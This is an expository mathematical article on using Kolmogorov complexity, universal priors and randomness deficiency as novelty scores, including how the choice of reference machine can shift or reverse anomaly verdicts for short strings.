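# Description length and universal priors as measures of novelty: does the choice of reference machine bring the arbitrariness back?

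## Code length, Kolmogorov complexity and the hope for a novelty score free of representation

Novelty detection, also called anomaly detection or outlier detection, is the task of finding the objects in a dataset that do not fit with the rest. Physicists use it to look for particle collisions that known physics does not explain. Engineers want medical or driving software to recognise an input unlike anything in its training data, so that a person can check the result. Most methods compute a novelty score, which measures how unusual an object is, and flag the object when the score crosses a threshold.

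A novelty score may be a distance from the average, a probability, or the length of a description. Description length is attractive because regularity of any kind, in any object, makes a short description possible. In the 1960s mathematicians made the idea exact by taking descriptions to be computer programs. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Most novelty scores depend on how people have chosen to represent the data, and the hope is that Kolmogorov complexity does not. But programs run on a particular computer, and changing the computer can shift every complexity by up to a fixed number of bits.

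### Scores that depend on units

We can score how unusual a newcomer to a group of adults is by their distance from the group's average, say a height of 1.70 m and a weight of 70 kg. Suppose a tall newcomer is 2.10 m and 71 kg, and a heavy one is 1.72 m and 80 kg. In metres and kilograms, the tall newcomer is √(0.40² + 1²) ≈ 1.08 from the average and the heavy one is √(0.02² + 10²) ≈ 10.0, so the heavy one scores as far more unusual. Changing only the unit of height to centimetres makes the distances 40.0 and 10.2, which reverses the order.

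Practitioners rescale their features before computing distances. Without that step, according to *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020), features with wide ranges dominate, and a method can miss anomalies that appear only in a small-scale feature. Rescaling only partly solves this problem, because information about units is often missing, according to *A Novel Data Pre-processing Technique* (2021), and the recorded scale may suit the task poorly even when the analyst knows it.

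Scores based on probability density fare better under a plain change of units, because a linear change multiplies every density by the same factor and preserves their order. A non-linear change multiplies them by different factors, which can change their order. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) give the example y = e^(-x) in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, a paper for particle physicists, who can describe the same collision in many coordinates. If x follows the standard bell curve, its density is 0.054 at x = 2 and 0.242 at x = -1, so x = 2 is the rarer point. In the new coordinate, the density at each point is multiplied by 1/y, which equals e^x. The densities become 0.399 and 0.089, so x = -1 is now the rarer point.

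Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, given unlimited data and computing capacity, an anomaly detector's results should not change under any continuous invertible change of representation, because the new representation carries the same information about the object. Density scores violate this principle. One invertible map spreads the data evenly over a cube, where every point has the same density, and other maps can be chosen to produce almost any ranking of the points. Estimating the density more accurately would not help, because the argument already assumes that the density is known perfectly.

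In ordinary statistics, only the ratio of two densities avoids dependence on the choice of coordinates. An invertible change of coordinates multiplies both densities at a point by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. But the ratio requires a second distribution, and someone looking for an unknown kind of novelty does not usually have one.

### Codes and probabilities

Data in a computer are finite strings of bits, for which code length takes the place of density. A lossless code assigns each object its own binary codeword. In *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, Bédard (2025) gives the example of four letters encoded as A = 0, B = 10, C = 110 and D = 111. This is a prefix code, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can split a stream of bits into codewords without separators. The stream 0111010110 decodes from left to right as ADABC, and each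 letter is certain as soon as its last bit arrives.

Short codewords are a limited resource. Whatever prefix code one builds, its codeword lengths l(x) satisfy the Kraft inequality:

Σ 2^(-l(x)) ≤ 1

To see why, let each codeword w stand for the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with w. That interval has length 2^(-|w|), where |w| is the number of bits in w. Two such intervals overlap only when one codeword begins with the other, which a prefix code rules out, so the lengths of the intervals add up to at most 1. Conversely, for any list of codeword lengths that satisfies the inequality, one can lay the intervals out in order, longest first, and read off a prefix code.

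Suppose a probability distribution P, the typical model, describes ordinary data. The code with the shortest average length under P uses -log2 P(x) bits for the object x. This is because any lengths with Σ 2^(-l(x)) = 1 define a distribution Q(x) = 2^(-l(x)), and the average of -log2 Q(x) under P is smallest when Q equals P. (Real codewords have whole numbers of bits, and rounding up adds less than one bit per object.) Bédard illustrates this with a race between eight horses, with winning chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and four times 1/64. A code with equal lengths needs 3 bits to report the winner. The ideal code uses 1 bit for the favourite and 6 for each of the four outsiders, and averages 2 bits.

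So a choice of code amounts to a choice of probabilities, and -log2 P(x) is a natural novelty score because less probable records get longer codes. The score is also invariant in a modest sense. If someone renames the records one for one and gives each new name the old one's probability, every record keeps its code length.

Yet the score can miss obvious patterns. For 100 tosses of a fair coin, the usual model gives every sequence probability 2^(-100), so the ideal code gives every sequence 100 bits. A run of 100 heads scores the same as a sequence with no pattern. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, describe this as a paradox that has persisted in probability theory from its origins to its modern axioms. Anyone who saw 100 heads would call the result extraordinary, apparently because it can be described so briefly.

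### Shortest programs

The idea of a "shortest description" leads to a contradiction if any description in English is allowed. The phrase "the smallest number not describable in twenty syllables or fewer" would describe that number in nineteen. This is Berry's paradox, and the way around it is to allow only descriptions that a machine can execute.

Fix a reference machine U, a universal computer that can run any program. Let it read its program one bit at a time and stop by itself, with no marker to show where the program ends. Then no halting program is the beginning of another, and the programs themselves form a prefix code. The Kolmogorov complexity of x is the length of the shortest one that outputs x:

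K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

(An older variant, plain complexity, drops the condition on where programs end. For a string of n bits, the two differ by at most a constant multiple of log n.) The conditional complexity K_U(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the machine also receives y as input, without counting the length of y. In a novelty score, y can describe the typical model, so that whatever ordinary objects have in common adds nothing to the length.

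Bédard illustrates what this measure captures with the first ten billion decimal digits of π. A statistician who counts digit frequencies finds all ten digits about equally common and concludes that the message needs more than 33 billion bits. But a program of a few lines can generate the digits by summing a series for π. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n-10) programs shorter than n - 10 bits, so under one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than 10 bits. A program can always include its output in full, which takes n bits plus the few needed to specify n.

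One can also feed the machine random bits. The chance that coin tosses spell out a given program p is 2^(-|p|), and the chance that U outputs x is therefore

m_U(x) = Σ 2^(-|p|), summed over all p with U(p) = x

This is the universal prior, or algorithmic probability. By the Kraft inequality, its sum over all x is at most 1, and any shortfall is the probability of programs that never halt. For prediction, a more useful quantity is the probability that the machine's output begins with x, whatever follows. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) uses this quantity.

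The coding theorem links the two measures:

K_U(x) = -log2 m_U(x) + O(1)

Here O(1) stands for a quantity that stays within a fixed bound for all x. One direction is immediate, since the shortest program alone contributes 2^(-K_U(x)) to the sum. The other direction is surprising, because x might have so many longer programs that their weights add up to much more. The proof builds a machine T that runs all programs in rotation and keeps a running total, for each x, of the weight of the programs that have so far produced it. When the total for x first reaches 2^(-k), T reserves a codeword of k + 1 bits for x. Each codeword reserved for x has at most half the weight of the next shorter one, so together they weigh no more than m_U(x), and the Kraft inequality guarantees that there is room for the codewords of all objects. The shortest codeword for x has about -log2 m_U(x) bits. Since U can simulate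 T using a fixed number of extra bits, x has a program on U of nearly that length, even if most of its weight comes from longer programs.

### The invariance theorem

Every definition above carries the subscript U. The invariance theorem limits how much the subscript matters: for any two reference machines U and V there is a constant c(U,V) such that

|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| ≤ c(U,V) for every x

The proof consists of writing an interpreter. Because U is universal, some fixed string of bits r makes it behave like V, so that U(rq) = V(q) for every program q. Let q be the shortest program for x on V, with length K_V(x). Then rq outputs x on U, and

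K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |r|

Similarly, another string s makes V behave like U, so K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + |s|. The constant c(U,V) is the larger of |r| and |s|. Neither string depends on x, just as a LISP interpreter has the same length whichever program it runs.

The same argument applies to the universal prior, except that extra bits in code length become a multiplicative factor in probability. Random input to U begins with r with probability 2^(-|r|), after which U acts like V, so m_U(x) is at least 2^(-|r|) m_V(x). A 100-bit interpreter can therefore make m_U(x) smaller than m_V(x) by a factor of up to about 10^30. The argument also holds for a machine that turns random bits into samples from a computable distribution P. The prior is universal in the sense that, for any such P, m_U(x) is smaller than P(x) by at most a fixed factor.

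*Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2008) gives a proof for plain complexity in which the constant, the length of r, is 2|e| + 1. Here e is a program that defines V, and its length is doubled to mark where e ends. The theorem requires a reference machine that can simulate every other machine by adding a fixed number of bits for each machine, however long the simulated program is. Bédard mentions a machine that can simulate every other but for which the theorem fails. It requires the simulated program in unary notation, as a long row of identical symbols, so the added length grows with the program.

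Three people found the theorem independently. Ray Solomonoff, who wanted a general method of induction, published in 1964. Andrei Kolmogorov, who wanted a measure of the information in a single object, published in 1965, and Gregory Chaitin, who was interested in randomness, in 1966. Chaitin and Leonid Levin introduced the prefix version of complexity in the 1970s.

### What recoding can and cannot change

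The theorem has a companion that bears directly on the height-and-weight example. Let f be a computable map that sends different objects to different objects. Then

K_U(f(x)) = K_U(x) + O(1)

Adding instructions for computing f to the shortest program for x gives a program for f(x), and adding instructions for undoing f to the shortest program for f(x) gives a program for x. The complexities of x and f(x) therefore differ by at most a constant that depends only on the length of those instructions. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff conclude that all representations of the integers lead to the same complexity, up to a constant, as long as each can be computed from the others. Converting metres to centimetres changes the complexity by only a few bits. An encrypted photograph looks like static to a statistical model without the key, yet its complexity can exceed that of the original by no more than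 the length of the key and the cipher program, plus a constant for joining them.

This is close to what Le Lan and Dinh asked for, with "the same verdict" weakened to "the same score within a constant". To see where the constant comes from, let W be the machine that runs U and then undoes f on the output. A program produces x on W exactly when it produces f(x) on U, so K_W(x) = K_U(f(x)). Recoding the data therefore has the same effect as changing the machine. The freedom to choose a representation remains as the freedom to choose U, and the invariance theorem bounds its effect on the score by a constant.

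The result also depends on f being one-to-one. If f discards information, only the upper bound is guaranteed, so K_U(f(x)) is at most K_U(x) plus a constant and may be far smaller. Reducing a detailed image to its average brightness, for example, removes almost all its complexity, along with whatever made it unusual. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the universal prior is approximately invariant under regrouping, as when an ornithologist who has been recording ravens as black, white or coloured merges the last two into "not black". But this invariance applies to the total weight of a group, compared with the weight the prior would give the merged category directly, and not to the score of an individual member.

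Rounding is a common way to lose information without noticing. On paper y = e^(-x) is invertible, but to two decimal places x = 6 and x = 7 both become 0.00. A density score implicitly assumes that values are rounded to a grid in this way. If the grid has equal cells of width d, a cell around x has probability of roughly p(x)d, where p is the density, and takes about -log2 p(x) - log2 d bits to encode. Equal cells in x are unequal cells in y, so the reversal in the physics example corresponds to a different choice of which differences to record, and no theorem about K determines that choice.

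Someone must decide which record of an event counts as the object before anyone can ask how complex it is. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff borrow a textbook case, the distribution of six balls over three cells. An observer who can tell the balls apart and the cells apart has 729 possible records. One who only counts the balls in each cell has 28, and one who cannot distinguish the cells either has 7. Suppose all six balls land in the first cell. If the possible records within each scheme have equal weight, this outcome takes 9.5 bits to encode in the finest scheme, 4.8 in the middle one and 2.8 in the coarsest, where the record shows only that all six balls share a cell.

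### The constant and the single object

Even with a fixed object and machine, no program can compute K_U for every string. The proof adapts Berry's paradox. If a program could compute K_U, we could extend it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with complexity above B. The extended program would need a fixed number of bits plus about 2 log2 B bits to specify B, and for large B this total is less than B. A program shorter than B bits would then print a string whose shortest program is longer than B bits, which is a contradiction.

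We can approximate K from above by running all programs in rotation and recording the shortest one that has so far produced x. The estimate never rises, and it reaches K_U(x) after a finite time, but there is no general way to recognise when it has. K has no useful approximation from below, because any computable function that never exceeds K is bounded. A short program therefore proves that an object is regular, but failing to find one leaves the question open, except for objects of very low complexity. Any usable score must replace K with something computable.

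The additive constant is a separate difficulty, and more computing power would not remove it. It matters in novelty detection because the string being scored has a fixed length. Bédard calls the choice of machine irrelevant for large enough strings, which is right for a theory about what happens as strings grow. Suppose that c(U,V) is 1,000 bits. For a file with a complexity of ten million bits, that is one part in ten thousand. For a sensor reading of 500 bits, it is more than the number of bits needed to quote the reading in full. A verdict based on K_U alone is guaranteed to survive a switch to V only if the score is more than c(U,V) bits from the threshold, and the order of two objects is guaranteed to survive only if their complexities differ by more than twice that.

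Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of bits would matter little when scoring a novel, but it would make the score of a sensor reading useless. The theorem also applies to unreasonable machines, since a machine with one chosen object built into it satisfies every condition above. This leaves open whether the constant is harmless when there is only one object to judge and someone had to choose the machine.

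## Randomness deficiency: a universal test for outliers

The typical model's ideal code and the shortest program each give an object a code length, and neither length works as a novelty score by itself. The ideal code for a fair coin does not distinguish 100 heads from any other sequence. Kolmogorov complexity does, but it ignores what is ordinary for the source. If a smoke alarm normally logs nothing but zeros, a log with a very short program means that all is well. Subtracting one length from the other removes both faults. For a typical model P and a reference machine U, let

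d_U(x) = -log2 P(x) - K_U(x|P)

This number, the randomness deficiency of x, is the length in bits of the code that would be ideal if x came from P, minus the length of the shortest program for x on a machine that receives P as input. One hundred heads have a deficiency of 100 minus the length of a short program. The smoke alarm's zeros have a deficiency of about 0, because their code under the model is already short.

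### Bets and tests

The score grew out of attempts to define when a single sequence is random. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, retells an example of Levin's. A ruling party wins 30 elections in a row, each time with a vote share of the form 0.99x, and in every second election the digit x matches the corresponding digit of π. Most people would suspect fraud, even though every sequence of 30 final digits would have the same probability, about 10^(-30), if the elections were fair.

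A sceptic could have made a bet, because anyone who claims that the data follow a distribution P should accept any bet that costs 1 and pays at most 1 on average under P. A bet that pays 10^15 if all 15 digits match π, and nothing otherwise, meets that condition and would have ruined the government. But nobody would have thought of this bet before the first election.

Statistical tests have the same structure. Per Martin-Löf, a Swedish mathematician who visited Kolmogorov in Moscow in 1964 and 1965, defined a test as a score d for which high values are rare under P:

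P(d(x) ≥ m) ≤ 2^(-m) for every m

Vitányi's *Randomness* gives a simple example of a Martin-Löf test, which scores a string by the number of zeros at its start. With a fair coin, the chance of a score of m or more is 2^(-m). Levin's kind of test instead requires the expected value of 2^d under P to be at most 1, where d is the score. This makes 2^d the payoff of a one-unit bet whose expected payoff is at most one unit. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing, 2025) calls the two kinds p-tests and e-tests. Every e-test is also a p-test, because if outcomes with a total probability above 2^(-m) paid 2^m or more, the average payoff would exceed 1. In the other direction, *Algorithmic Tests and Randomness with Respect to a Class of Measures* (Bienvenu, Gács and colleagues, 2011) shows that the best Martin-Löf score exceeds the best Levin score by at most twice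 the logarithm of the Levin score, plus a constant. For a Levin score of 64 bits, that is 12 bits plus the constant.

Both definitions allow tests designed with hindsight. For any string x0 of n coin tosses, a test can give n to x0 and 0 to every other string. This test is valid because x0 has probability 2^(-n), and x0 fails it badly. Vitányi describes the same problem for infinite sequences. Each sequence has probability zero, so "differs from this sequence" is a law that holds with probability one, and no sequence obeys all such laws.

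Martin-Löf's remedy was to admit only semicomputable tests, meaning those for which a program can produce rising approximations that converge to d(x). Running the program longer can reveal more anomalies but cannot rule out any already found. This restriction is enough for infinite sequences but not for finite strings. A program can contain any finite string, including x0, so tests chosen with hindsight must also be penalized.

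### One test that dominates the others

Suppose an analyst has many e-tests d_1, d_2, ... and gives each a weight w_i, with weights that add up to at most 1. Splitting the stake among the corresponding bets gives another acceptable bet, whose score is

log2 Σ w_i 2^(d_i(x))

This combined score is never more than -log2 w_i below d_i(x). With 1,000 equally weighted tests, the analyst can look at the object before picking the test that gives it the highest score, provided they subtract about 10 bits from that score. Ebtekar and colleagues compare choosing the weights to choosing a prior in Bayesian statistics, and note that no choice suits every purpose.

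The universal test includes all semicomputable e-tests and gives the i-th the weight 2^(-K_U(i|P)). The reference machine U affects the score through these weights, because a test with a shorter description on U gets a larger weight. The test designed for x0 adds n bits to the score of x0, but its weight subtracts about as many bits as a description of x0 takes, so there is a net gain only if x0 is compressible.

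Up to a constant, this combination is the randomness deficiency. The theorem, in the form Gács proves, is that d_U is itself a semicomputable e-test and dominates every other: for each such test d' there is a constant c with

d'(x) ≤ d_U(x) + c for every x

To prove it, put Q(x) = P(x) 2^(d'(x)). Because d' is an e-test, the values Q(x) add up to at most 1, and because d' is semicomputable, a program with access to P can approximate them from below. The proof of the coding theorem needed nothing more. Its method of reserving codewords gives x a codeword of at most -log2 Q(x) + 2 bits, and U can imitate the machine that reads these codewords at a fixed extra cost. So

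K_U(x|P) ≤ -log2 Q(x) + c = -log2 P(x) - d'(x) + c

and moving the terms around gives the theorem. The argument needs P to be computable. Otherwise a program could not approximate Q from the test, or the deficiency from shorter and shorter programs for x.

The constant c is roughly the length of a description of d' on U. In the election example, 15 decimal digits take 15 × log2 10 ≈ 50 bits, about six characters of program text. On a machine with a short built-in command for π, the record scores nearly 50 bits. If generating the digits of π instead takes a 300-bit program, the shortest description of the 30 digits just quotes them, and the score stays near zero. The party would have to continue the pattern for more than 180 elections before using the program for π made the description shorter. Domination up to a constant therefore guarantees that the score will eventually reveal any computable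 pattern, but not that it will do so within the data at hand.

### False alarms on any machine

The false-alarm guarantee has no such constant in it. Averaging 2^(d_U) over ordinary objects cancels P:

Σ P(x) 2^(d_U(x)) = Σ 2^(-K_U(x|P)) ≤ 1

The last step is the Kraft inequality for the programs of U. (Objects with P(x) = 0 drop out of the sum on the left, which only lowers the total.) If more than a fraction 2^(-t) of ordinary objects scored t or more, those objects alone would push the average above 1. Hence

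P(d_U(x) ≥ t) ≤ 2^(-t)

A threshold of 20 bits flags at most about one ordinary object in a million. The derivation does not depend on the choice of machine U, so the bound holds even for a machine built to favour certain objects. It also holds when a computable prefix code replaces K, which makes practical versions of the comparison possible. *Adjusted Kolmogorov Complexity of Binary Words with Empirical Entropy Normalization* (2025) presents one such version, but it uses the empirical entropy of the string itself as the baseline. The model is therefore not fixed in advance, and this derivation does not directly apply.

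The guarantee limits false alarms on ordinary objects but doesn't limit missed anomalies. Two machines can both satisfy it and flag different objects. The limit applies per object, so a system that checks a million records a day at a threshold of 20 bits may raise about one false alarm daily. Epstein (2024), in *On the Existence of Anomalies, The Reals Case*, argues that large collections almost inevitably contain objects with high scores. He uses a theorem that any set of 2^s different strings contains one with a deficiency of roughly s, unless the set carries a great deal of information about which programs halt. To rule out that exception in nature, he relies on an unprovable postulate of Levin's.

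### A ratio with a universal alternative

By the coding theorem, 2^(-K_U(x|P)) equals the universal prior m_U(x|P) up to a constant factor, where the machine again receives P as input. The deficiency is therefore a log-likelihood ratio:

d_U(x) = log2 [ m_U(x|P) / P(x) ] + O(1)

A likelihood ratio compares how probable an object is under two explanations. When the alternative is a known distribution Q, Neyman and Pearson showed that the ratio Q(x)/P(x) gives the most powerful test for telling Q from P. When the kind of novelty is unknown, the universal prior can replace Q. It dominates every computable Q up to a constant factor, so d_U(x) falls short of log2 [Q(x)/P(x)] by at most a constant for any such Q.

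Like its two terms, the ratio changes by at most a constant under a computable one-to-one recoding, provided that each object keeps its probability under its new name. For a map f that discards information, Gács proves that the deficiency of f(x), measured against the distribution that P induces on the summaries, exceeds the deficiency of x by at most a constant that depends on f and P. Summarizing can therefore hide an anomaly, but it can create a large one only if f or P is complex.

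### What the score flags

Ebtekar and colleagues use a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) to show how the deficiency differs from a score based on density. If the mean is 0, a reading of 0 has the highest density, so by that measure it is the least unusual. But suppose a sensor with standard deviation 1 records ten decimal places. The reading 0.0000000000 has a probability of about 0.4 × 10^(-10), so the ideal code uses 34.5 bits for it, while a very short program can print it. The score is 34.5 bits minus the length of that program. A neighbour such as 0.7316402958 has nearly the same probability but no description shorter than its digits, so it scores about 0. An engineer might well want to be alerted to the exact zero, since it often comes from a broken sensor. With only two decimal places, however, the ideal code uses just 8 bits for 0.00, so a short program can save almost nothing.

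Values in the tails score highly too. For a reading z standard deviations from the mean, at a fixed precision, Ebtekar and colleagues obtain a lower bound of

(log2 e / 2) z² - 2 log2 |x - μ|

up to a constant, where μ is the mean. With z = 8 and a standard deviation of 1, this is 46 - 6 = 40 bits. The familiar z² is also a valid e-test, since its average is 1, but at z = 8 it pays only 64, or 6 bits. The subtracted term in the bound is the cost of saying how far out the reading lies. Without that cost, the average payoff e^(z²/2) would be infinite and the test invalid.

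For a uniform distribution over strings of n bits, the formula reduces to n - K_U(x|n), so the score is the number of bits a program can save. Martin-Löf's universal test has this form, but with plain complexity instead of prefix complexity. Vitányi gives the string 01000110110000010100111001, which looks like coin tosses but lists the binary strings in order (0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and so on). This string is only 26 bits long, so the rule may take longer to state than the string itself. The first million bits of the same list would score nearly a million on any reasonable machine.

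### Long codes and short codes

Several published methods flag records that compress badly, whereas the randomness deficiency is high when an object has an unexpectedly short program. Ebtekar and colleagues use a string of biased bits to resolve this conflict. Let each of m bits independently be 1 with probability p. A string with ℓ ones costs -ℓ log2 p - (m - ℓ) log2(1 - p) bits under the ideal code. Another way to describe the string is to state ℓ and then the string's position in a list of all m-bit strings with ℓ ones. For m = 1,000 and p = 0.1, stating ℓ takes about 10 bits, and the two descriptions have the following lengths, leaving out the constant for the machine.

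| Number of ones | Ideal code under P | Description by count and position | Score, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 215 bits | 148 bits | 67 bits |
| 100 | 469 bits | 474 bits | -5 bits |
| 200 | 786 bits | 727 bits | 59 bits |

Most strings with 200 ones have no description much shorter than the one in the table. They therefore compress worse than an ordinary string with 100 ones, and a method that looks for long codes would flag them. The deficiency also flags them, because the typical model assigns them an even longer code. In general, a string from this source can have an unusually long shortest program only if it has too many ones, and the extra ones raise the ideal code length faster than the program length. For long strings, the score grows like m times the relative entropy (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the observed frequency ℓ/m and p.

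The string with 20 ones shows how the methods differ. A search for long codes misses it because its code is short by either measure, although a string with so few ones is very rare. Such a search can also flag ordinary records. If a source sends 100 zeros half the time and 100 random bits the other half, the average ideal code length is 51 bits, and each random record needs about 101. A rule that flags anything far above the average would then flag half of all ordinary traffic, even though the deficiency of those records is about 0.

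So the methods often measure different terms of the same formula. A compressor fitted to ordinary data estimates -log2 P(x), the positive term in the deficiency. The formula then subtracts the length of the shortest program, which corrects for objects that are improbable under P only because the source produces very many different objects of that kind.

### Tracing an anomaly to its cause

In a complex system, one fault can make many measurements unusual. Engineers then want to know which component failed first. Ebtekar and colleagues describe such a system by a causal Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a mechanism: a rule that gives its probabilities once the values of its direct causes are known. For a cause x and an effect y, they define a conditional score

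d(y|x) = -log2 P(y|x) - K(y | x, mechanism for y)

and prove that d(x,y) = d(x) + d(y|x) up to a constant. For larger networks, the score of the whole observation is the sum of one conditional score per mechanism, so a high total points to the mechanisms that misbehaved. It follows that weak anomalies do not cause strong ones. If only one mechanism misbehaved, no variable downstream can score higher than that mechanism's conditional score, again up to a constant.

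The probability terms always add up in this way. The complexity terms do so only if the mechanism that produces y doesn't help compress x, which is part of the paper's assumption of "independence of mechanisms". A counterexample in the paper shows why this matters. Let x be a string of n fair coin tosses, and let the mechanism for y combine x with a fixed incompressible string x0 by the XOR operation, which outputs 0 wherever two bits agree and 1 wherever they differ. Suppose x happens to equal x0. By itself x looks random, so it scores about 0. The mechanism worked as usual, so the conditional score is also about 0. Yet y consists of n zeros, and the pair scores about n bits, because a short program can read x0 out of the mechanism. Neither x nor the mechanism accounts for the anomaly. By chance this would happen once in 2^n trials, but someone who knew x0 could bring it about on purpose,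 so the assumption may fail under deliberate attack.

In the paper's one small experiment, four variables form a chain, each equal to the previous one plus noise drawn uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1 with ten decimal digits. In each run the researchers picked one variable at random and set all but one digit of its noise to zero, so that it shared most of its digits with its predecessor. They used the Lempel-Ziv compressor, which detects repeated stretches of text, and approximated a variable's conditional complexity by how much the compressed output grew when they added the variable to its predecessor. The variable with the smallest increase was the root cause, the one they had altered, in all 100 runs.

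This experiment is very weak evidence about real systems. Ordinary noise would have so few non-zero digits about once in a billion draws, and repeated digits are the kind of pattern that Lempel-Ziv compression exploits. Every run contained exactly one fault among four candidates, so the experiment did not measure false alarms. Subtracting neighbouring values would also have exposed the fault without a compressor. The paper describes the experiment as a toy scenario and its own contribution as "purely conceptual".

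In their view, the theory is useful in practice as a guide to calibrating simpler scores. In a linear system with Gaussian noise, for example, the leading term of the deficiency is proportional to the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the average while accounting for the variables' scales and correlations. This squared distance splits exactly into one squared noise term per mechanism, with no unknown constant. A later paper, *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (2026), also uses computable scores, which Budhathoki and colleagues proposed in 2022, to test whether a causal diagram is correct. Each score is the negative logarithm of the probability that a chosen feature would be at least as extreme as observed. These scores are easy to interpret, but someone must choose the feature in advance, a step the universal test was meant to remove.

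### The model and the machine

With randomness deficiency, the analyst no longer has to choose which feature to test, but must still choose the distribution P. Muchnik, Semenov and Uspensky (1998) stress in *Mathematical metaphysics of randomness* that judging randomness requires choosing a probabilistic model first. A long sequence with equal numbers of zeros and ones looks normal for a fair coin but suspicious for a coin that lands on zero twice as often as on one. An all-zero sequence counts as random under a distribution that gives it positive probability.

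An error in P also breaks the false-alarm guarantee, which covers only objects generated by P. Suppose the model says that 10% of bits are ones when the true rate is 12%. The relative entropy is then about 0.003 bits per bit of data, so ordinary records gain about 3 bits of deficiency per thousand bits. An ordinary record of a million bits scores roughly 3,000 and sets off the alarm at any sensible threshold, although the only fault is a small error in the estimated frequency.

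The choice of machine matters more for short records than for long ones. Replacing U with V changes each score by at most c(U,V) bits, however long the record. For the million-bit record, a few hundred bits either way would not change the verdict. The ten-digit sensor reading can be compressed by at most about 34 bits, so the choice of machine could decide whether an exact zero counts as an outlier, even if the model were perfect.

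## A reference machine built to reverse a verdict

The invariance theorem covers every universal machine, including one designed around a particular object. Such a machine can give an ordinary object a very short program, which makes it an outlier, or give an outlier a very long one, which makes it look ordinary. Both machines take only a few lines to define.

### A one-bit program for a chosen string

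Start with a reference machine U and pick any string x*. Let V be a machine that reads the first bit of its program. If the bit is 0, V prints x* and stops. If the bit is 1, V runs U on the rest of the program. Then

K_V(x*) = 1, and K_V(x) = K_U(x) + 1 for every other x

This shortcut machine meets every condition for a reference machine. Its programs still mark their own end, because the program 0 is not the beginning of any program that starts with 1, and every other program is a 1 followed by a program for U. It is also universal, because if a string r makes U behave like some machine M, then 1r makes V behave like M.

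U can imitate V too, but it needs a long program to do so. Suppose a string s makes U behave like V. Then s0 is a program for x* on U, so s has at least K_U(x*) - 1 bits. If x* is a patternless string of 1,000 bits, s must in effect contain a copy of it. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, describe a similar machine, an idea they take from the philosopher Kevin Kelly. They describe complexity as "buried" inside the machine, where program length no longer reflects it. A single instruction in a programming language can have the same effect. Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013), in *LT²C²*, note that a sequence may look highly complex and still take only one character in a language that has a symbol for it.

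If the typical model is the uniform distribution over strings of 1,000 bits, a string's novelty score is its randomness deficiency, which is 1,000 minus the length of its shortest program. Both machines receive the model as input, and V passes it on to U. Let x* be a string whose shortest program on U is 1,000 bits long. It scores 0 on U but 999 on V, where its shortest program is one bit long. Every other string needs at least two bits on V, so x* is the strongest outlier there of all 2^1000 strings, ahead of the string of 1,000 zeros.

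### A header that hides a simple string

Hiding an outlier takes a different design. Choose a string x* and a number k, and let W be a machine that accepts programs of two kinds. If the program starts with 0, W runs U on the rest, but goes into an endless loop if the result is x*. If the program starts with k ones, W runs U on the rest without any restriction. Any other opening leads to an endless loop. So

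K_W(x*) = K_U(x*) + k, and K_W(x) = K_U(x) + 1 for every other x

The header of k ones makes W universal, because after reading it W does exactly what U does. Without the header, W could not imitate a machine that prints x*.

Now let x* be the string of 1,000 zeros, and suppose that it has a 20-bit program on U. Its score on U is 980, far above a threshold of 20 bits. On W, every program for x* needs a 1,000-bit header, even one that lists all the zeros, so the shortest has 1,020 bits and the score is -20. The zeros therefore look less regular on W than most results of coin tosses, which score about -1.

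| String of 1,000 bits | Score on U | Score on the shortcut machine V | Score on the header machine W |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patternless string built into V | 0 | 999 | -1 |
| All zeros, the string hidden by W | 980 | 979 | -20 |
| Any other string with a 1,000-bit shortest program on U | 0 | -1 | -1 |

Measuring the length of a machine's own description can expose some tailored machines, but not all. It exposes the shortcut machine, which takes about 1,000 bits to describe on U. It doesn't expose the header machine, W, which is awkward to program but simple to describe, because "all zeros" and "k = 1,000" are both short to state.

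### The order of the choices

These machines do not contradict the invariance theorem, which allows the constant to depend on both machines. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, a dissertation on Solomonoff's theory, explains the apparent conflict by the order in which people make their choices. If I fix a machine and you fix another, our complexities stay within a constant of each other on every string we then examine. If I fix a machine and a string, and you choose your machine afterwards, you can make our complexities for that string differ by as much as you like. In symbols:

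For all U and V there is a c such that, for every x, |K_U(x) - K_V(x)| ≤ c

For all U, x and m there is a V such that K_V(x) - K_U(x) ≥ m

The header machine with k = m proves the second statement. A machine chosen later can lengthen an object's shortest program without limit but cannot shorten it below one bit. Tailoring the machine can therefore lower the object's score without limit but cannot raise it above -log2 P(x) - 1. If the typical model gives an object a probability of one in a thousand, its ideal code is about 10 bits long, so no machine can raise its score above about 9.

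When both machines are fixed first, their values for complexity per bit get closer as strings grow, because the total complexities differ by at most a constant. Sterkenburg describes a view, which he thinks many specialists hold, that Kolmogorov complexity measures how fast complexity grows along an endless stream of data. The choice of reference machine doesn't affect whether complexity stays bounded, grows like the logarithm of the length or grows in proportion to the length. This view is compatible with calling the complexity of a single finite string "meaningless", as Muchnik, Semenov and Uspensky did.

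Suppose the header machine required its 1,000-bit header for every string of only zeros. The string of 1,000 zeros would stay hidden, but 2,000 zeros would score nearly 1,000 bits, because the ideal code gets longer while the header stays at 1,000 bits. A header that grew with the string would hide all of these strings, but the machine could then no longer simulate U with a fixed number of extra bits, so it would not qualify as a reference machine.

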